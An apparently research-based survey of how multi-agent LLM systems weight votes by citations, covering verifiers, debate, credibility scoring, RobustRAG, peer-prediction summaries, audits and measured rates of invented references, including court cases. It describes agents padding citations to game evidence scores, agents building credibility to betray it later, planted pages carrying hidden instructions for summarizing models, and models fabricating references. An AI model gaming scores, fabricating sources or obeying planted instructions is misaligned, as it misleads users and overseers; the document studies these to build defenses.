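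When there are several attempts at a task, the system picks the one whose final result has the best status. In the main text, ties go to the attempt that violates the fewest of the task's advisory requirements, but in an appendix they are decided by the share of requirements verified. Any remaining ties are left unresolved.

The main test used five recorded attempts at each of the 89 computer tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. The choice of attempt mattered on the 36 tasks where some attempts had passed and others had failed. The system chose a passing attempt on 30 of them, compared with 24 for a rival that used the same model to score transcripts. The rival's best published setup, which used a different model, chose a passing attempt on about 28. A method got credit if any attempt it ranked first had passed. This probably helps a system that uses a few broad grades, because they produce more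 ties than numerical scores.

Sun and colleagues also let an agent use the verifier while it worked. Each agent tried each task once.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved without the verifier | Solved with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (public problems) | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 |
| CyberGym (selected tasks) | 50 | 37 | 45 |

These are large gains, but they came with about ten times the running time, and no comparison gave the plain agent the same resources.

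In two of the six mistakes in the main test, the system verified a failed attempt by comparing it with files that the agent had produced. A citation checker would make the same mistake if it accepted the agent's summary of a paper as evidence of what the paper says. In two other cases, the system rejected the only passing attempt because it read one requirement too literally. In the last two, it could not run the decisive checks.

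### Verified quotations in debate

Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested part of this idea in an earlier experiment on debates, reported in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two copies of a model read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. A judge who could not see the story then chose between the answers. Software marked the debaters' quotations as verified if they matched the story's text exactly and as unverified otherwise. Judges were instructed to trust only verified quotations.

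| Help given to the judge | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% right | 48% right |
| One adviser, assigned the right answer half the time | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

When a model judged the debates, accuracy fell if the debaters could argue but not use the quotation tool, because the debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. Accuracy was highest when debaters could only quote, which suggests that the checked text accounted for much of the judge's accuracy. But model judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite their instructions, which is a good reason to have software remove unverified material instead of asking a judge to ignore it.

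Later results are mixed. Fleming, in *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, repeated the experiment on 40 questions and found that debate raised a model judge's accuracy from 40% to 82.5%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* found that debate also beat a single adviser, by 10% overall, for people who already had views on the subject. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave debaters no special access to the answers. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop was not statistically significant.

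Chen and colleagues found that the debaters' goals can matter more than quotation checks. They asked debaters to cooperate in finding the truth, and added exact-match quotation checks, statements of confidence and self-criticism. Without these additions, cooperative debate still scored 85.6 out of 100 on a measure of error detection, compared with 57.3 for competitive debate. The judge could read the disputed material, so it needed verified quotations less than a judge who could not.

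### Costs and blind spots

Checking takes time. In the main test by Sun and colleagues, producing an attempt took about three minutes, but verifying it took tens of minutes. Looking up a reference is much quicker than testing software, but a deep research report can contain many references. Rasheed and colleagues argue that as reports become easy to produce, checking them becomes the bottleneck. Random checks reduce the work, but they also let some bad answers through, as Glazer and Rubinstein's examples show.

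Counting only checked citations favors sources that are free to read. If a system can open a personal blog but not a paywalled medical journal, the blog can earn weight while the journal article stays unresolved. The system could reduce this bias by paying for journal access, and an abstract may be enough to settle some claims.

Some true answers have no source to cite. Khan and colleagues note that strong models may know things that are hard to cite or verify. An agent may also have worked out the answer itself, or may be claiming that something does not exist, such as a trial of a certain drug in children. A verifier can sometimes check the answer directly, without a reference. On one FrontierMath problem, the verifier used mathematical analysis to refute an agent's answer that was too close to the true value for a numerical test to tell them apart, and the agent then corrected it. But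 many historical or medical claims have no comparable test, and an agent that is right about one of these without a source would get only its basic vote.

Finally, a set of citations can mislead even if every one of them is verified. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman whose chart shows a lower lifetime cost for one model. The chart may be accurate, but the salesman chose what to put on it. Similarly, an agent could cite the three studies that agree with it and leave out seven that don't. Finding the missing studies takes an independent retrieval check. A planted page would also pass verification.

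## The case for basing weight on something other than citations

Suppose a system counts a citation only after checking that the source exists and supports the claim. An agent that is unsure about a drug's side effects can fill its answer with easy claims, such as who makes the drug and when a regulator approved it, and cite a sound source for each. Every citation passes and the answer's evidence score rises, but the claim about side effects has no better support than before.

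Some people argue that checking citations is not enough, because once a visible feature earns weight, agents and their developers will produce it for its own sake. This is a version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Defenders of checking can reply that only citations for the disputed claim should count. That would stop the padding in this example, but the agent could still leave out studies that contradict its answer. Critics would therefore base weight mainly on things that an agent cannot write into its own answer.

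### A model of manipulable data

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, give this argument a precise form. Their examples include websites that want a high search ranking and borrowers who want a good credit score, but the model also fits agents that compete for weight in a vote. Each agent has a true quality η, which here is the reliability of its answer. It also has a gaming ability γ, which is its tendency to raise its score without improving the answer. The designer sees only the score x, here the evidence score, and sets the agent's weight Y by a linear rule:

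Y = βx + β₀

The number β says how strongly weight depends on the score. Agents respond to the rule, so the score itself depends on β:

x = η + mβγ

Here m measures how easy the score is to manipulate. If β is zero, no agent has a reason to pad, so the score equals the agent's true reliability. The more the designer relies on the score, the more padding it contains.

The designer wants Y to be as close as possible to η. If reliability and gaming ability are uncorrelated, and β₀ corrects for the average amount of padding, the expected squared error is

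(1 − β)²Var(η) + m²β⁴Var(γ)

The first term is the cost of using too little of the information in the score, and the second is the cost of gaming. The second term grows very quickly because a higher β both causes more padding and makes each unit of padding count for more. If m and both variances equal 1, the error is (1 − β)² + β⁴, which gives these results:

| How the designer chooses β | β | Expected squared error |
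|---|---|---|
| Ignores the score | 0 | 1.00 |
| Commits in advance to the best rule | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Keeps re-estimating until β stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Makes a naive forecast from data without gaming | 1 | 1.00 |

The best rule puts less weight on the score than a naive forecaster would. The naive forecaster studies answers written before citations earned any weight. In those answers the score equals reliability, so the forecaster sets β, the weight on the score, to 1. The agents then start padding their citations, and the result is as bad as ignoring the score. Setting β slightly below 1 loses almost no information, because (1 − β)² is nearly flat there, but it greatly reduces the harm from gaming.

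A designer who notices the padding might repeatedly collect new data and re-estimate β until it settles at 0.68. That value is still too high, because each estimate treats the current padding as fixed when a lower β would reduce it. The designer does better by committing to 0.59. This takes discipline, because agents pad less under that rule and the new data would seem to justify raising β to 0.74.

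Frankel and Kartik prove that the best β to commit to is always below any positive value at which re-estimating could settle. It is usually below the naive value too, except when the more reliable agents pad less and the score is hard to manipulate. In that case, padding narrows the gap between good and bad agents' scores, and a β above 1 can restore it.

Under this model, citations should still earn some weight, because the best β is above zero. The best β approaches 1 as manipulation becomes harder, so good citation checks would justify giving citations more weight. The damage comes from differences in padding between agents. If they all padded equally, the designer could subtract the same amount from every score.

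The model describes AI agents only if they respond to the rule. A language model adjusts to a voting rule only if the rule reaches it through its prompt or training. The response can then be large, as Naboulsi found by adding a request for citations to the prompt.

When a designer can choose among several features, Frankel and Kartik suggest most reducing the weight of those that are easiest to manipulate. In credit scoring, for example, this could favor the length of a person's credit history over their current credit use. Several proposals would weight agents' votes by a feature meant to be similarly hard to manipulate.

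### Weight from past performance

One candidate is an agent's record. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, start every agent with a credibility of 0.5 and update it after each question:

new credibility = old credibility × (1 + s·c·r)

Here s is a step size, c is the agent's contribution to the group's answer, and r is a reward between −1 for a bad answer and 1 for a good one. An agent that contributed heavily to a wrong answer loses the most, while one the group ignored loses little. If the agents work separately, the system can calculate contributions by comparing the reward with and without each agent's answer. If they talk to each other, an LLM judge estimates the contributions from the transcript. The agents never see these numbers, which makes the numbers harder to game.

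In their main tests, Ebrahimi and colleagues used teams of five agents, three of which were told to introduce subtle errors. They ran the tests with three small open models on mathematics and research questions, and compared the results with those of the same coordinating model without credibility scores. The paper's text reports gains of 6 to 30 percentage points in every setting, but its table shows changes from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 51, with a median gain of about 10. In the setup closest to a weighted vote, the agents did not communicate, and credibility scores raised the share of fully correct answers by only 2 to 6 points over equal weights on three sets of questions and not at all on the fourth.

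A simple majority vote also beat the credibility system on grade-school mathematics, even though most of the agents were supposed to mislead. Some of those agents switched to the right answer during the discussion. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the difficulty of judging contributions to mathematical reasoning, since misjudging a contribution can give a bad agent more weight.

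The main weakness of this approach is that it needs a judge that can tell whether the answer was right. In these tests a stronger model, GPT-4o mini, set the rewards. Replacing it with a small Llama model cut the accuracy of the best team on grade-school mathematics by 54%. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that if a much better judge is available, it may make more sense to have that judge answer the question. And if the judge gives higher rewards to answers with many references, citation inflation will affect the record too.

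An agent can also build a good record, later betray that trust, and keep most of the credibility it gained, because the update rule ignores how much is at stake. Suppose the step size is a hypothetical 0.1 and an agent contributes one fifth of each of 20 good answers. Its credibility rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × 1.02²⁰, or about 0.74. If it alone then causes a bad answer to an important question, its credibility falls only to 0.67, still well above where it started.

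Records of past accuracy don't help in choosing among copies of one model that are equally accurate on average. Kook and colleagues found evidence scores useful in this case.

He, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility Governance*, try to build a record without an answer key. An agent's weight is its confidence multiplied by e²ᶜ, where c is its credibility, so a rise of 0.5 in credibility multiplies the weight by about 2.7. Credibility changes after each round:

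new c = old c + 0.1 × (change in support signal) × e^(−0.5r)

The support signal tracks whether the agent's chosen option is gaining support, and r is that option's share of the weighted vote. New support raises the signal more when it comes from credible agents, and a penalty applies to sudden surges of support from agents with little credibility. Because of the last factor in the formula, agents gain more by backing an option before it becomes popular.

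He and colleagues tested Credibility Governance in a simulation where 100 language-model agents chose between two scientific research programs over 30 rounds. They arbitrarily designated one program as the true one and made it progress faster, but the agents could observe that progress only through noise. Seventy agents began on the wrong side. On average over ten runs, the group moved to the right side under Credibility Governance, but drifted further from it under both equal votes and votes weighted by staked wealth.

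This system rewards agents for backing whatever is about to gain support, whether or not it is true. It works when agents change their minds because of evidence. He and colleagues tried rewarding measured progress instead, which is closer to the truth, but this worked worse because progress over a single round was too noisy. Their system also held up better than the alternatives against several kinds of attack. But they did not test agents that build up credibility to exploit it later, or groups that collude to imitate a genuine change of opinion.

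### Weight from inside the model

A group can also weight answers by the model's internal activity, which an agent cannot easily write into its answer. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a simple classifier on the activations a model produces as it writes right and wrong answers, then use it to estimate how likely a new answer is to be right. The group chooses the answer with the highest average confidence, so an answer from one agent at 0.8 beats an answer shared by two agents at 0.6 and 0.4.

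When agents were weighted by the confidence read from their activations, the group answered every mathematics and safety question correctly, even with six of the seven agents unreliable. Asking the agents to state their confidence worked nearly as well on mathematics, with 90% to 100% of answers correct, but only 20% to 40% were correct on safety. This is weak evidence because Zheng and colleagues used only ten questions per task and chose them to separate strong models from weak ones. The method also requires access to the model's activations, which outsiders usually lack for commercial models. And it may not help against planted sources, since an agent that has accepted a false page could show the same internal confidence as one that has read a true page.

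### Limits on influence

A designer can also limit how much weight any agent may have, whatever it is based on. In the earlier five-agent example, the wrong pair won by 6 to 4.5. Capping each weight at 2 reduces the pair's total to 4, so the right answer wins by 4.5 to 4. Any cap below 2.25 would also make the right answer win.

A cap on weights doesn't require the system to identify which agents are padding their citations, but it also limits a minority that is right. If every weight lies between 1 and 2, a group needs more than a third of the agents to outvote a united opposition, which means at least three out of eight. Kook and colleagues' method gained most when only one or two of the eight runs were right, so a similar cap could remove much of its advantage.

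Capping each agent's weight also does little against a planted page that misleads several agents at once. Defending against that requires a limit on the influence of each source. RobustRAG (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) has a language model answer from each retrieved passage separately and then combines the answers. If three of ten passages are planted, they can corrupt only three of the ten answers, even if they contain instructions to ignore the other passages. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) describes this approach as provably limiting the damage that a small number of corrupted passages can do. This protection fails when most of the passages are planted. The approach may also struggle with questions that require facts from two different passages.

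### Rewards for agreement with independent sources

Jiang and colleagues' own method, Truthful Text Summarization, gives a source influence if it agrees with other sources in an informative way. Neither its tone nor the number of references in it enters the score. The method has four steps:

1. Divide the sources at random into two groups.
2. Summarize each group and break the summary into simple claims.
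3. Record whether each source supports, contradicts or does not address each claim from the other group's summary.
4. Score every source, drop those below a cutoff, and summarize the rest.

Because the claims come from the other group, a source cannot influence the questions on which the system grades it.

The scoring rule comes from peer prediction, a family of methods for rewarding honest reports when nobody can check the truth directly. To score source i against another source j, the system compares their positions on the same claim and then on two different claims:

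score = 1[i and j agree on claim k] − 1[i's position on claim l matches j's position on claim m]

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The system averages the result over all claims and all other sources.

The subtraction removes agreement that doesn't depend on the content of the claims. Two pages that contradict every claim agree on every claim, but their positions also match on every pair of different claims, so their score is 1 − 1 = 0. If half the claims are true, two pages that judge every claim correctly also agree on every claim, but their positions on different claims match only about half the time, so their average score is about 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

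Jiang and colleagues prove that, given enough claims and certain assumptions, careful and honest reporting is a source's best strategy. They tested the method with seven model-written sources per question. Four were faithful to a reference text and one was correct but brief. The other two gave the same wrong answer, and one of them also contained hidden instructions for the model writing the summary. The table shows how often the final summary answered the question correctly.

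| Method | Questions typed into Google | ClashEval (news, drugs, records and other topics) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | 25.1% | 15.6% |
| Summary of claims that most sources support | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| Truthful Text Summarization | 72.3% | 77.1% |

In another test, truthful sources were mixed with one adversarial source and four sources that contradicted every claim. A rule that scored sources by their agreement with the majority gave those four the highest scores, and its summaries were right 9.5% of the time. Truthful Text Summarization scored the four close to zero and was right 74.2% of the time. But Jiang and colleagues removed sources scoring below 0.01 in this test, compared with 0.06 in the main experiment. The truthful sources' scores averaged about 0.03, so the higher cutoff would probably have removed most of them. A deployed system would not know in advance which cutoff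 to use.

In a small test based on real web pages, the method also outperformed an ordinary summary, getting 65.9% of 43 questions right compared with 46.3%. The page with hidden instructions had an average score of 0.021, clearly below the others. Less reassuringly, the page that was merely deceptive averaged 0.047, almost the same as the lowest-scoring truthful source at 0.049.

The method's main weakness is its dependence on independent sources. The proof assumes that sources err independently and are, on average, informative about the truth. If several planted pages told one detailed false story, supporting and contradicting the same claims, they would agree with one another just as accurate pages do. The four sources in the experiment were much easier to detect because they contradicted everything.

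The method can fail even when sources are honest, if most of them are wrong. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that if ten sources support one claim and a single source contradicts it, agreement alone gives no reason to prefer the single source. They suggest removing near-duplicates first and giving more weight to outlets with a good reputation. A system that used this method to score agents instead of web pages would have the same problem if the agents were all built on one model.

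Cost is a smaller problem. Scoring cost about seven cents per question at commercial prices, and a system could run it on a sample of questions to build reputations for its sources.

### Random audits with penalties

The random checks in Glazer and Rubinstein's models take place before the decision, and the most the speaker can lose is that decision. An audit can take place after the vote and carry a lasting penalty. Because the system audits only some answers, it can examine each one thoroughly, for example with an independent retrieval check.

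How often must the system catch an agent for citation inflation to stop paying? Let g be the agent's gain if nobody catches it, L its loss if somebody does, and p the probability of detection. The expected gain from inflation is

(1 − p)g − pL

This is zero or negative when p(g + L) is at least g, which means

p ≥ g / (g + L)

With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 4, the agent must face a detection probability of at least 20%. A penalty of 9 would lower the requirement to 10%. If the only penalty were losing the gain, the system would have to catch every case.

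The detection probability is lower than the share of answers audited, because audits miss some inflated answers. If audits catch 80% of the inflated answers they check, the system must audit 25% of all answers for a detection probability of 20%. False alarms raise the required audit rate further because they reduce the reward for honesty. If audits also wrongly flag 5% of the honest answers they check, the system must audit about 26% of all answers, and an honest agent loses about 0.05 per answer on average.

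Combining rare audits with an enormous penalty would mean that each false alarm does great harm to an honest agent. The penalty is also limited if the system penalizes agents only by reducing their weight, since weight cannot fall below zero. An agent that expects to take part in few future votes would then have little to lose.

The calculation assumes that the penalty changes behavior, but cutting an agent's weight does not by itself change how its underlying model writes. The model will pad less only if developers train it on the audit results, or if the system selects for honest agents by dropping those that fail. Training might also teach the model to inflate its citations in ways that audits do not catch. An agent's operator may respond without any training if a failed audit loses them money or access. When none of these applies, the penalty does not deter padding, though it can still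 make later votes more accurate by reducing a bad agent's influence.

Audits have even less effect on someone who plants a page without running any agents, because the penalty falls on the agents that cite the page. Its publisher loses nothing unless the system also stops using the page.

He et al. recommend concentrating audits on the most influential agents and on sudden bursts of support, but they have not tested this. A system could also audit votes in which citation weights changed the winner, and refer unresolved disputes to people. Choosing audits this way would probably catch more harmful errors than auditing at random. But the probability of detection would then vary between answers, and an agent that could predict which answers would escape an audit could safely inflate their citations.

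## How often language models invent references

A system should decide how much effort to put into checking references based on how often agents invent them. Published estimates range from well under 1% to 95%. Much of the spread comes from what researchers tested, because a model recalling papers from memory invents far more references than one that searches the web.

### Why a model can cite a work that does not exist

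A language model writes by predicting which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. References follow a rigid pattern of surnames, year, title, journal and page numbers, and the training text contains so many of them that the model learns the pattern very well. The details of any one paper may have appeared in that text only a few times, or never. If the model can't reproduce them, it can still fill the pattern with names and words that suit the topic, and nothing in this process checks that the resulting reference exists. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes the invented references as correctly formatted, suited to the context and almost impossible to tell from real ones without looking them up.

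*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proves that models that have only learned to predict text well must invent some facts. The proof covers arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which nobody could work out from the rest of the training data. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 such statements, and 200 of them give facts that appear only once. The standard Good–Turing estimate then puts the chance that the next statement would contain a new fact at about 200/1,000, or 20%. A calibrated model, whose probabilities match real frequencies, must therefore assign about 20% of its probability to facts that weren't in its training text. Its training doesn't show which of these are true, and the false possibilities vastly outnumber the true ones, so it states a falsehood about 20% of the time. This would happen even if the training text contained no errors.

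The argument applies only partly to references. Books and articles tend to appear more than once in training data, and the paper finds no statistical reason why learning to predict text should lead a model to invent such facts. The proof may still apply to works that hardly anyone cites. Invented references to better-known works must have another cause, such as imperfect memory or later training that rewards answers with references.

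Experiments suggest that models invent references much more often when they have less memory of the literature. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models and found that famous titles recurred from run to run, while the models were more likely to make up less prominent works. The share of invented references rose from 28% for publications dated 2000 to 99% for those dated 2025, which had had little or no time to enter the training data. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes a similar result from psychiatry. When researchers asked for references on major depression, 6% were fake, compared with 28–29% for less-studied conditions such as binge eating disorder.

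Still, models sometimes have information that could expose a fake reference but don't use it. In another experiment that Rao and colleagues describe, models gave accurate author lists for real papers but inconsistent ones for papers they had made up.

### Why search does not end the problem

Web search gives the model real references to copy, so it should invent fewer. A developer could also have a program take every citation from a record of the pages the agent opened, so that the agent couldn't invent an address. WebGPT, an early browsing system from OpenAI, collected its references this way.

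Commercial products may let the model write the address as ordinary text, so it can produce one from memory even when it has just run a search. Rao and colleagues suggest that agents that read many pages may also blend parts of several real addresses into a plausible new one. They could not inspect how the products work, so this is a guess.

An agent that searches for references may also copy a fake one that already appears in a published paper or an AI-written summary. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication and exist only because other papers cite them.

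### Fake rulings in court

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions, records that lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six rulings that did not exist. When the court and the opposing lawyers questioned the rulings, the lawyers who had cited them submitted what looked like copies, which ChatGPT had also written and which contained further fake citations. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the fakes instead of correcting them.

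An invented ruling also passed through the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), the main public prosecutor in England and Wales. In April 2026 a senior prosecutor decided to continue prosecuting a child. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) reports that her written record of the decision cited a 2024 Court of Appeal ruling, *R v J*, three times, and that no such ruling exists. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. The child's lawyers found the error only after the CPS disclosed the record in October. In its judgment of 29 October, *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions*, the High Court called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but found that the error did not affect the outcome. The Guardian reported on 3 November that it understood the reference to have come from an AI response generated during an internet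 search. Rose's *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (2026) points out that this was not the first such incident at the CPS.

The number of known court cases has grown quickly. Charlotin's database held 149 in June 2025 and 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). It reached 1,455 by May 2026, and Vaquill, a legal data company, found 2,184 listed on 10 October. Of these, 1,492 were in the United States, where people representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), which reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in late October.

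These counts show that fake references get into important documents, but they don't give a rate, because nobody knows how many filings written with AI contained no fakes or contained fakes that nobody noticed. The database also includes other kinds of AI error, such as false quotations from real rulings.

### An audit of 111 million references

Scientific papers allow a better estimate, because researchers can look up nearly every work they cite. Zhao and colleagues examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four archives. Three mainly hold preprints, which authors post before peer review, and the fourth, PubMed Central, holds articles from peer-reviewed journals. The audit had three main steps:

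1. Search for each title in two large databases of academic work. This matched 95.1% of references.
2. Use a language model to remove items that are not academic references and to correct titles that the software had misread, then search again. This left 1.54% unmatched.
3. Look up the rest on Google Scholar, and accept a reference if there is a clear match or if several papers cite a work with the same title.

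A reference that fails all three steps may still be real, since the databases have gaps and software misreads titles. Zhao and colleagues therefore did not label individual references as fake. The unmatched share had been fairly stable until late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and they treated any later rise above that level as invention by language models. By August 2025 the estimates were:

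| Archive | Main content | Share of references invented | Number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints in mathematics, physics and computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Preprints in social science, law and the humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Peer-reviewed journal articles | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The headline figure of 146,932 invented references in 2025 is a projection. The data ended in August, and Zhao and colleagues assumed that the trends would continue until December.

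The true number could well be higher. The audit checked only titles, so a real title with the wrong authors would pass, although Naboulsi's stricter definition counts that as an invented reference. A fake title that several papers had copied could also pass the third step. The true number could also be lower, because the method assumes that ordinary mismatches stayed at their old level and would count a rise from any other cause as invention. The pattern across fields makes language models the most likely cause. On arXiv, subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more invented references (a correlation of 0.44), and the same was true of individual papers.

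Most of the affected papers contained only a few suspect references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by 0.1 points. Spot checks would often miss the same pattern in an agent's answer. If one of its 20 references is fake, checking one at random finds the fake 5% of the time. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models supply a mix of real and fake references, which authors adopt without checking them all.

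Human review removed few of the fake references. An estimated 78.8% of nonexistent references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, though their job is not to audit reference lists. In a sample of bioRxiv preprints that later appeared in journals, 85.3% of the nonexistent references were still in the published version.

### Agents that search the web

The audit measures what remains after people have chosen and edited the references. For a vote among agents, the share of fakes in the agents' own answers is more relevant. Rao and colleagues measured this share for web addresses in ten web-connected systems' answers to 100 research questions in Chinese and English. If a page returned an error or failed to load, they looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a public web archive. They counted the address as invented if they found no copy, and otherwise as a real page that had gone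 offline. They did not count pages that only blocked the checking software as dead.

Between 3.0% and 13.3% of the addresses were invented by this measure. The table shows six of the ten systems.

| System | Addresses per question | Counted as invented | Real but offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research | 113.1 | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 41.2 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 17.4 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
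| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 16.1 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 3.9 | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.4 | 5.4% | 0.0% |

The zeros in the last column are suspicious. Four OpenAI models produced about 110 dead addresses in total, and the archive had no copy of any of them. A search engine with a slightly outdated index should sometimes return real pages that have since disappeared, as seems to have happened with Claude. Rao and colleagues think the OpenAI models may have written at least some of the addresses without relying on search results.

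They also report that deep research agents invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for plain search models. This comparison is weaker than it looks because it includes only two deep research agents, and Google's supplied 73% of their addresses. Google's agent did much worse than Google's model with ordinary search, but OpenAI's did better than all four other OpenAI models in the test. The results show that one deep research agent had a serious problem, but not that long research generally leads to more invention.

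In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (September 2026), Amani, Lee and colleagues found much lower rates with the same basic test. They collected 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Among cited addresses that came from search results, they counted 2.00% as invented for ChatGPT, 1.73% for DeepSeek, 1.11% for Claude and 0.26% for Grok.

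Even these rates may be too high, because they include addresses that a model got from its search tool rather than inventing. Of the 3,482 addresses that Amani and colleagues counted as invented, only 95 came from outside the search results. Most of the other 3,387 were probably real pages that had gone offline before the archive saved them. If so, the models invented only about 0.05% of the 183,738 addresses they cited. That figure could be too low, because about a tenth of the addresses could not be verified and DeepSeek's logs would not show a citation from memory.

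The same flaw may have inflated the earlier results. Rao and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds, mainly because they excluded pages that blocked the checking software. But they acknowledge that the archive is incomplete, and a real page that it never saved would count as invented once it went offline. They did not report how many of the addresses counted as invented came from search results.

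### Why the estimates differ

| Study | What it examined | What counted as invented | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GhostCite* | References from 13 models | A work that does not exist | 14–95% |
| Rao and colleagues | Ten systems with web access | A dead address with no archived copy | 3–13% |
| Amani and colleagues | Four chat platforms in everyday use | A dead address with no archived copy | 0.3–2% of addresses from search |
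| Zhao and colleagues | Papers in four archives | Unmatched titles above the level before ChatGPT | 0.2–1.9% |

The first row is so much higher mainly because most experiments of this kind make models rely on memory. Even without search, the rate varies by model. Rao and colleagues cite a 2023 study by William Walters and Esther Wilder in which GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%. These experiments overstate how many invented references reach readers, since people who use a model's references may catch some of the fakes.

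The definition can't explain the gap between the second and third rows, because both studies used nearly the same test. One possible reason is the age of the models. Rao and colleagues' ten systems all date from 2024 or 2025, while the donated conversations also included newer models. When Amani and colleagues sent 1,000 prompts directly to models released in 2026, only one of the 526 addresses that GPT-5.3-chat cited from search results counted as invented. The share was 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.1% for Grok 4.3.

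The tasks also differed. Rao and colleagues used research questions, some of which led to reports with more than 100 citations, while the answers in everyday conversations typically had a handful. No study has varied the model and the task separately, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from better models.

Some published rates appear to disagree because they measure different things. Rao and colleagues cite an audit of papers from three language-technology conferences in which the share of papers with at least one invented reference rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. That is consistent with a much lower rate per reference, because each paper cites many works. Other studies count more than invented references as "hallucinations". UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a rate of 17–33% for legal research tools with search, but that figure also includes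 false claims about real cases.

A rate measured on web addresses can also miss invented works. An agent might attach a made-up title to the working home page of a real journal, and the citation would pass the test used by Rao and colleagues. The test could also count a real article as invented if an agent gets its address wrong.

A designer should expect a large share of the references from agents that answer from memory to be fake, especially on recent or obscure subjects. A rate of a few percent or less seems more realistic for current agents with search. Even a low rate could affect a close vote if the fakes look better than the average real reference.

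### Fakes with famous names

Zhao and colleagues tried to match the author names in invented references from arXiv papers to real researchers. These names were 22% less likely to match anyone than the names in real references, so many of them were also made up. But the researchers who did match had 69% more publications and 58% more citations than those listed in real references from the same month and field.

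An evidence score that rewards well-known authors would therefore give this second group of fakes more credit than typical genuine references. It would probably give the fakes with unknown names less credit. Zhao and colleagues did not calculate the net effect on any score. Checking whether an author exists would catch some of the fakes with made-up names but none of those with famous ones.

Other signs of quality can also mislead. In Walters and Wilder's study, the models always attributed invented articles to real journals. They also supplied a link for 18% of the fake references but only 5% of the real ones, so a score that rewarded links without opening them would have favored the fakes. Those models are now old, and the numbers may not hold for agents with search.

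A preference for famous work affects real references too. Rao and colleagues report that about 90% of the real references GPT-4o suggested from memory were among the 10% most cited papers in their field. A paper's fame may therefore indicate how easily the model recalls it more than how well it answers the question.

### Longer lists of references

A system that adds weight for each citation assumes that answers with more citations are better supported. Rao and colleagues tested part of this assumption with 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields. They recorded how many cited web addresses failed to load, but did not separate invented pages from real ones that had gone offline.

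| Model | Addresses per question | Failed to load |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 46.4 | 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.3 | 9.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.7 | 4.2% |

The model with the shortest citation lists had the most reliable ones. Rao and colleagues conclude that, if anything, reliability falls as the number of citations rises, perhaps because models that collect more sources are less selective. Three models are too few to establish such a trend, and the systems in the earlier test don't follow one. OpenAI's deep research agent gave about ten times as many addresses as GPT-4o search preview but invented a smaller share of them. It is safer to conclude that the number of citations is a poor guide to how reliable each one is.

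But the number of fakes can grow with the length of the list. Google's deep research agent gave 113.1 addresses per question, and 13.3% of them counted as invented, or about 15 per report. Google's model with ordinary search gave 16 addresses in total. In the earlier five-agent example, each citation that looked credible added 0.5 to an answer's weight. Fifteen fakes would add 7.5, while the three agents with the right answer had a total weight of 4.5.

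These results compare different models, but many voting systems run copies of a single model. Rao and colleagues did not test whether the same model's longer reference lists are less reliable than its shorter ones, which is what matters for those systems.

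## How often real sources are misread, unsuitable or planted

A reference can be real and still deserve no weight. The cited page may not contain the claim, it may be too weak a source for the question, or someone may have published it to mislead AI systems. In current agents with search, the first two problems are far more common than invented references.

### Three scores for each citation

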